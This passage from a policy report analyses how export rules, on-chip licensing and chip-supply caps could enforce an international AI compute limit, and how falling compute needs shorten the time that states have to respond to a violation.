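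The BIS rule requires a licence once a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes. It can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre cannot identify its customers' owners.

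A data centre that was already serving these customers has 90 days to get a licence. If it doesn't, it may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US Commerce Department also says it could add organisations to the Entity List or restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These are threatened sanctions meant to protect a limit on compute, though the United States set the limit alone. The 90 days end in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether data centres will comply.

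The rule would need several changes to work as a penalty for breaking a treaty. Ninety days is too long to stop a four-month run that took three months to detect and discuss. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also too high to protect MIRI's cap of 10^24, because 750 H100s could pass the cap in less than six weeks but would need more than ten years to reach the threshold. The rule also mostly works as denial, because Chinese companies need a licence whether or not China respects any limit. It would become a conditional penalty if the United States granted licences freely to companies from countries that kept an agreement and revoked them after a violation.

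The law is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. A foreign provider that expected to win in court might keep serving its customer during the case.

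Closing a customer's cloud access does not affect any chips in its own data centres, and the customer can hide behind intermediaries or divide its work among unconnected providers. It can also copy a half-trained model and finish training it elsewhere. Better security could prevent this by keeping the model's files inside the data centre where training began, so that a customer that lost access to the chips would also lose the unfinished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this level of security would take between one and five years to achieve.

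Cutting off services because of a false alarm would do more immediate harm than halting deliveries. Companies that had done nothing wrong would lose services they used every day, and some might not survive a long interruption. Providers could limit the damage by stopping only large training jobs and letting customers keep using existing models.

Chipmakers could also build in a secure component that checks for a digitally signed licence, valid for a fixed period or number of operations. If the licence ran out before a new one arrived, the chip would slow down or stop. Under a related measure in MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could switch off chips remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them.

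This could work even if the chips were in the violator's own country. If each renewal needed approval, the chips would stop working when governments failed to agree, whereas under ordinary sanctions the violator could carry on. In the example, that would save the month that governments spend deciding.

On-chip controls are not ready. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure versions would be possible in months. MIRI's researchers rely on these estimates and saw little progress over the following year. They say inspectors might be able to fit controls to existing chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were.

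Those estimates also assume a state that might tamper with its chips but would face serious consequences if caught. A state that had decided to break the agreement openly could take the chips apart, and a licence would delay it only for as long as that took.

Chips already in use would be the largest gap. If every new chip needed a licence from tomorrow, the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts in the world today still wouldn't need one. Passing 10^27 operations within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, or roughly 0.4 percent of that number. New production would gradually make the old chips a small share of the total, but as MIRI's researchers point out, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. China would also have to build the same controls into its own chips.

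Short licences stop a violator sooner but create more chances for error. If inspectors wrongly refuse one renewal in a hundred, a data centre with monthly licences has an 11 percent chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year, and one with weekly licences has a 41 percent chance. A short grace period would give inspectors time to correct a mistake, but a violator could use that time to keep training.

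The hardest question is who should issue the licences. If both the United States and China had to sign each licence, either could shut down the other's data centres at any time, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running whatever it did with them, and the penalty would work only against other countries. Hackers might also steal the signing keys, or attack the system that delivers the licences and stop chips all over the world.

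Buyers already worry about such controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia said publicly that its chips had no kill switches. A government that believed a foreign rival could turn off its chips would have one more reason to make its own.

### How falling compute needs shorten the time

All these calculations assume that a forbidden run will keep taking four months. But even at the lowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a state that kept the same chips could finish the run much sooner.

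| Years from now | Time needed for today's four-month run | H100s that could do the work of 16 today | Operations that match 10^24 today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 months | 16 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 41 days | 5 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 14 days | 2 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 5 days | 0.6 | 4 × 10^22 |

After one year, the four-month run would take less than two months, so inspectors who needed two months to detect it would find it only after it had finished. After three years, a single H100 could do what previously took 16, so monitoring large clusters would no longer be enough. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 per year, the four-month run would take two days after one year.

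Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by MIRI's researchers, estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut a four-month run to 17 days, and a state that made it in secret could act before anyone else knew that the inspection schedule was out of date.

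MIRI's draft would ban research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately lower the compute limits for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. A research ban may be the only way to keep a fixed cap meaningful for decades, but it would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. MIRI's researchers think that between thousands and tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor through interviews, auditors and whistleblowers. But a handful of them could make a discovery without a large data centre, so a threat of sanctions would do little to deter states that thought they could keep such work secret.

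Breakout time can shrink even without new discoveries, because countries keep buying chips for permitted uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Each country's compute doubles every six months while AI development stands still. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months.

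In the model, the leader responds to a violation by restarting its own development, but the same time limit applies to sanctions. The 15-month response in the example would be too late even for a violation that began on the first day of the pause. A response that took six months in total would be in time at first but too late by the end of the second year.

Gan also finds that a shorter response time makes deterrence more expensive, because inspectors must monitor more closely to catch a violation in time. With the model's illustrative figures, a voluntary agreement is worth its cost to both countries for just under 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would be worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile. The result also depends on how equal the two countries are. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4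 months instead of 12, so an agreement would be harder to protect if China closed its current gap in chips.

Limiting the supply of new chips would give penalties more time to take effect. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production at a level that replaced old chips and allowed some growth, so that no country could build up a large reserve before leaving the agreement. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China would both have to accept the cap.
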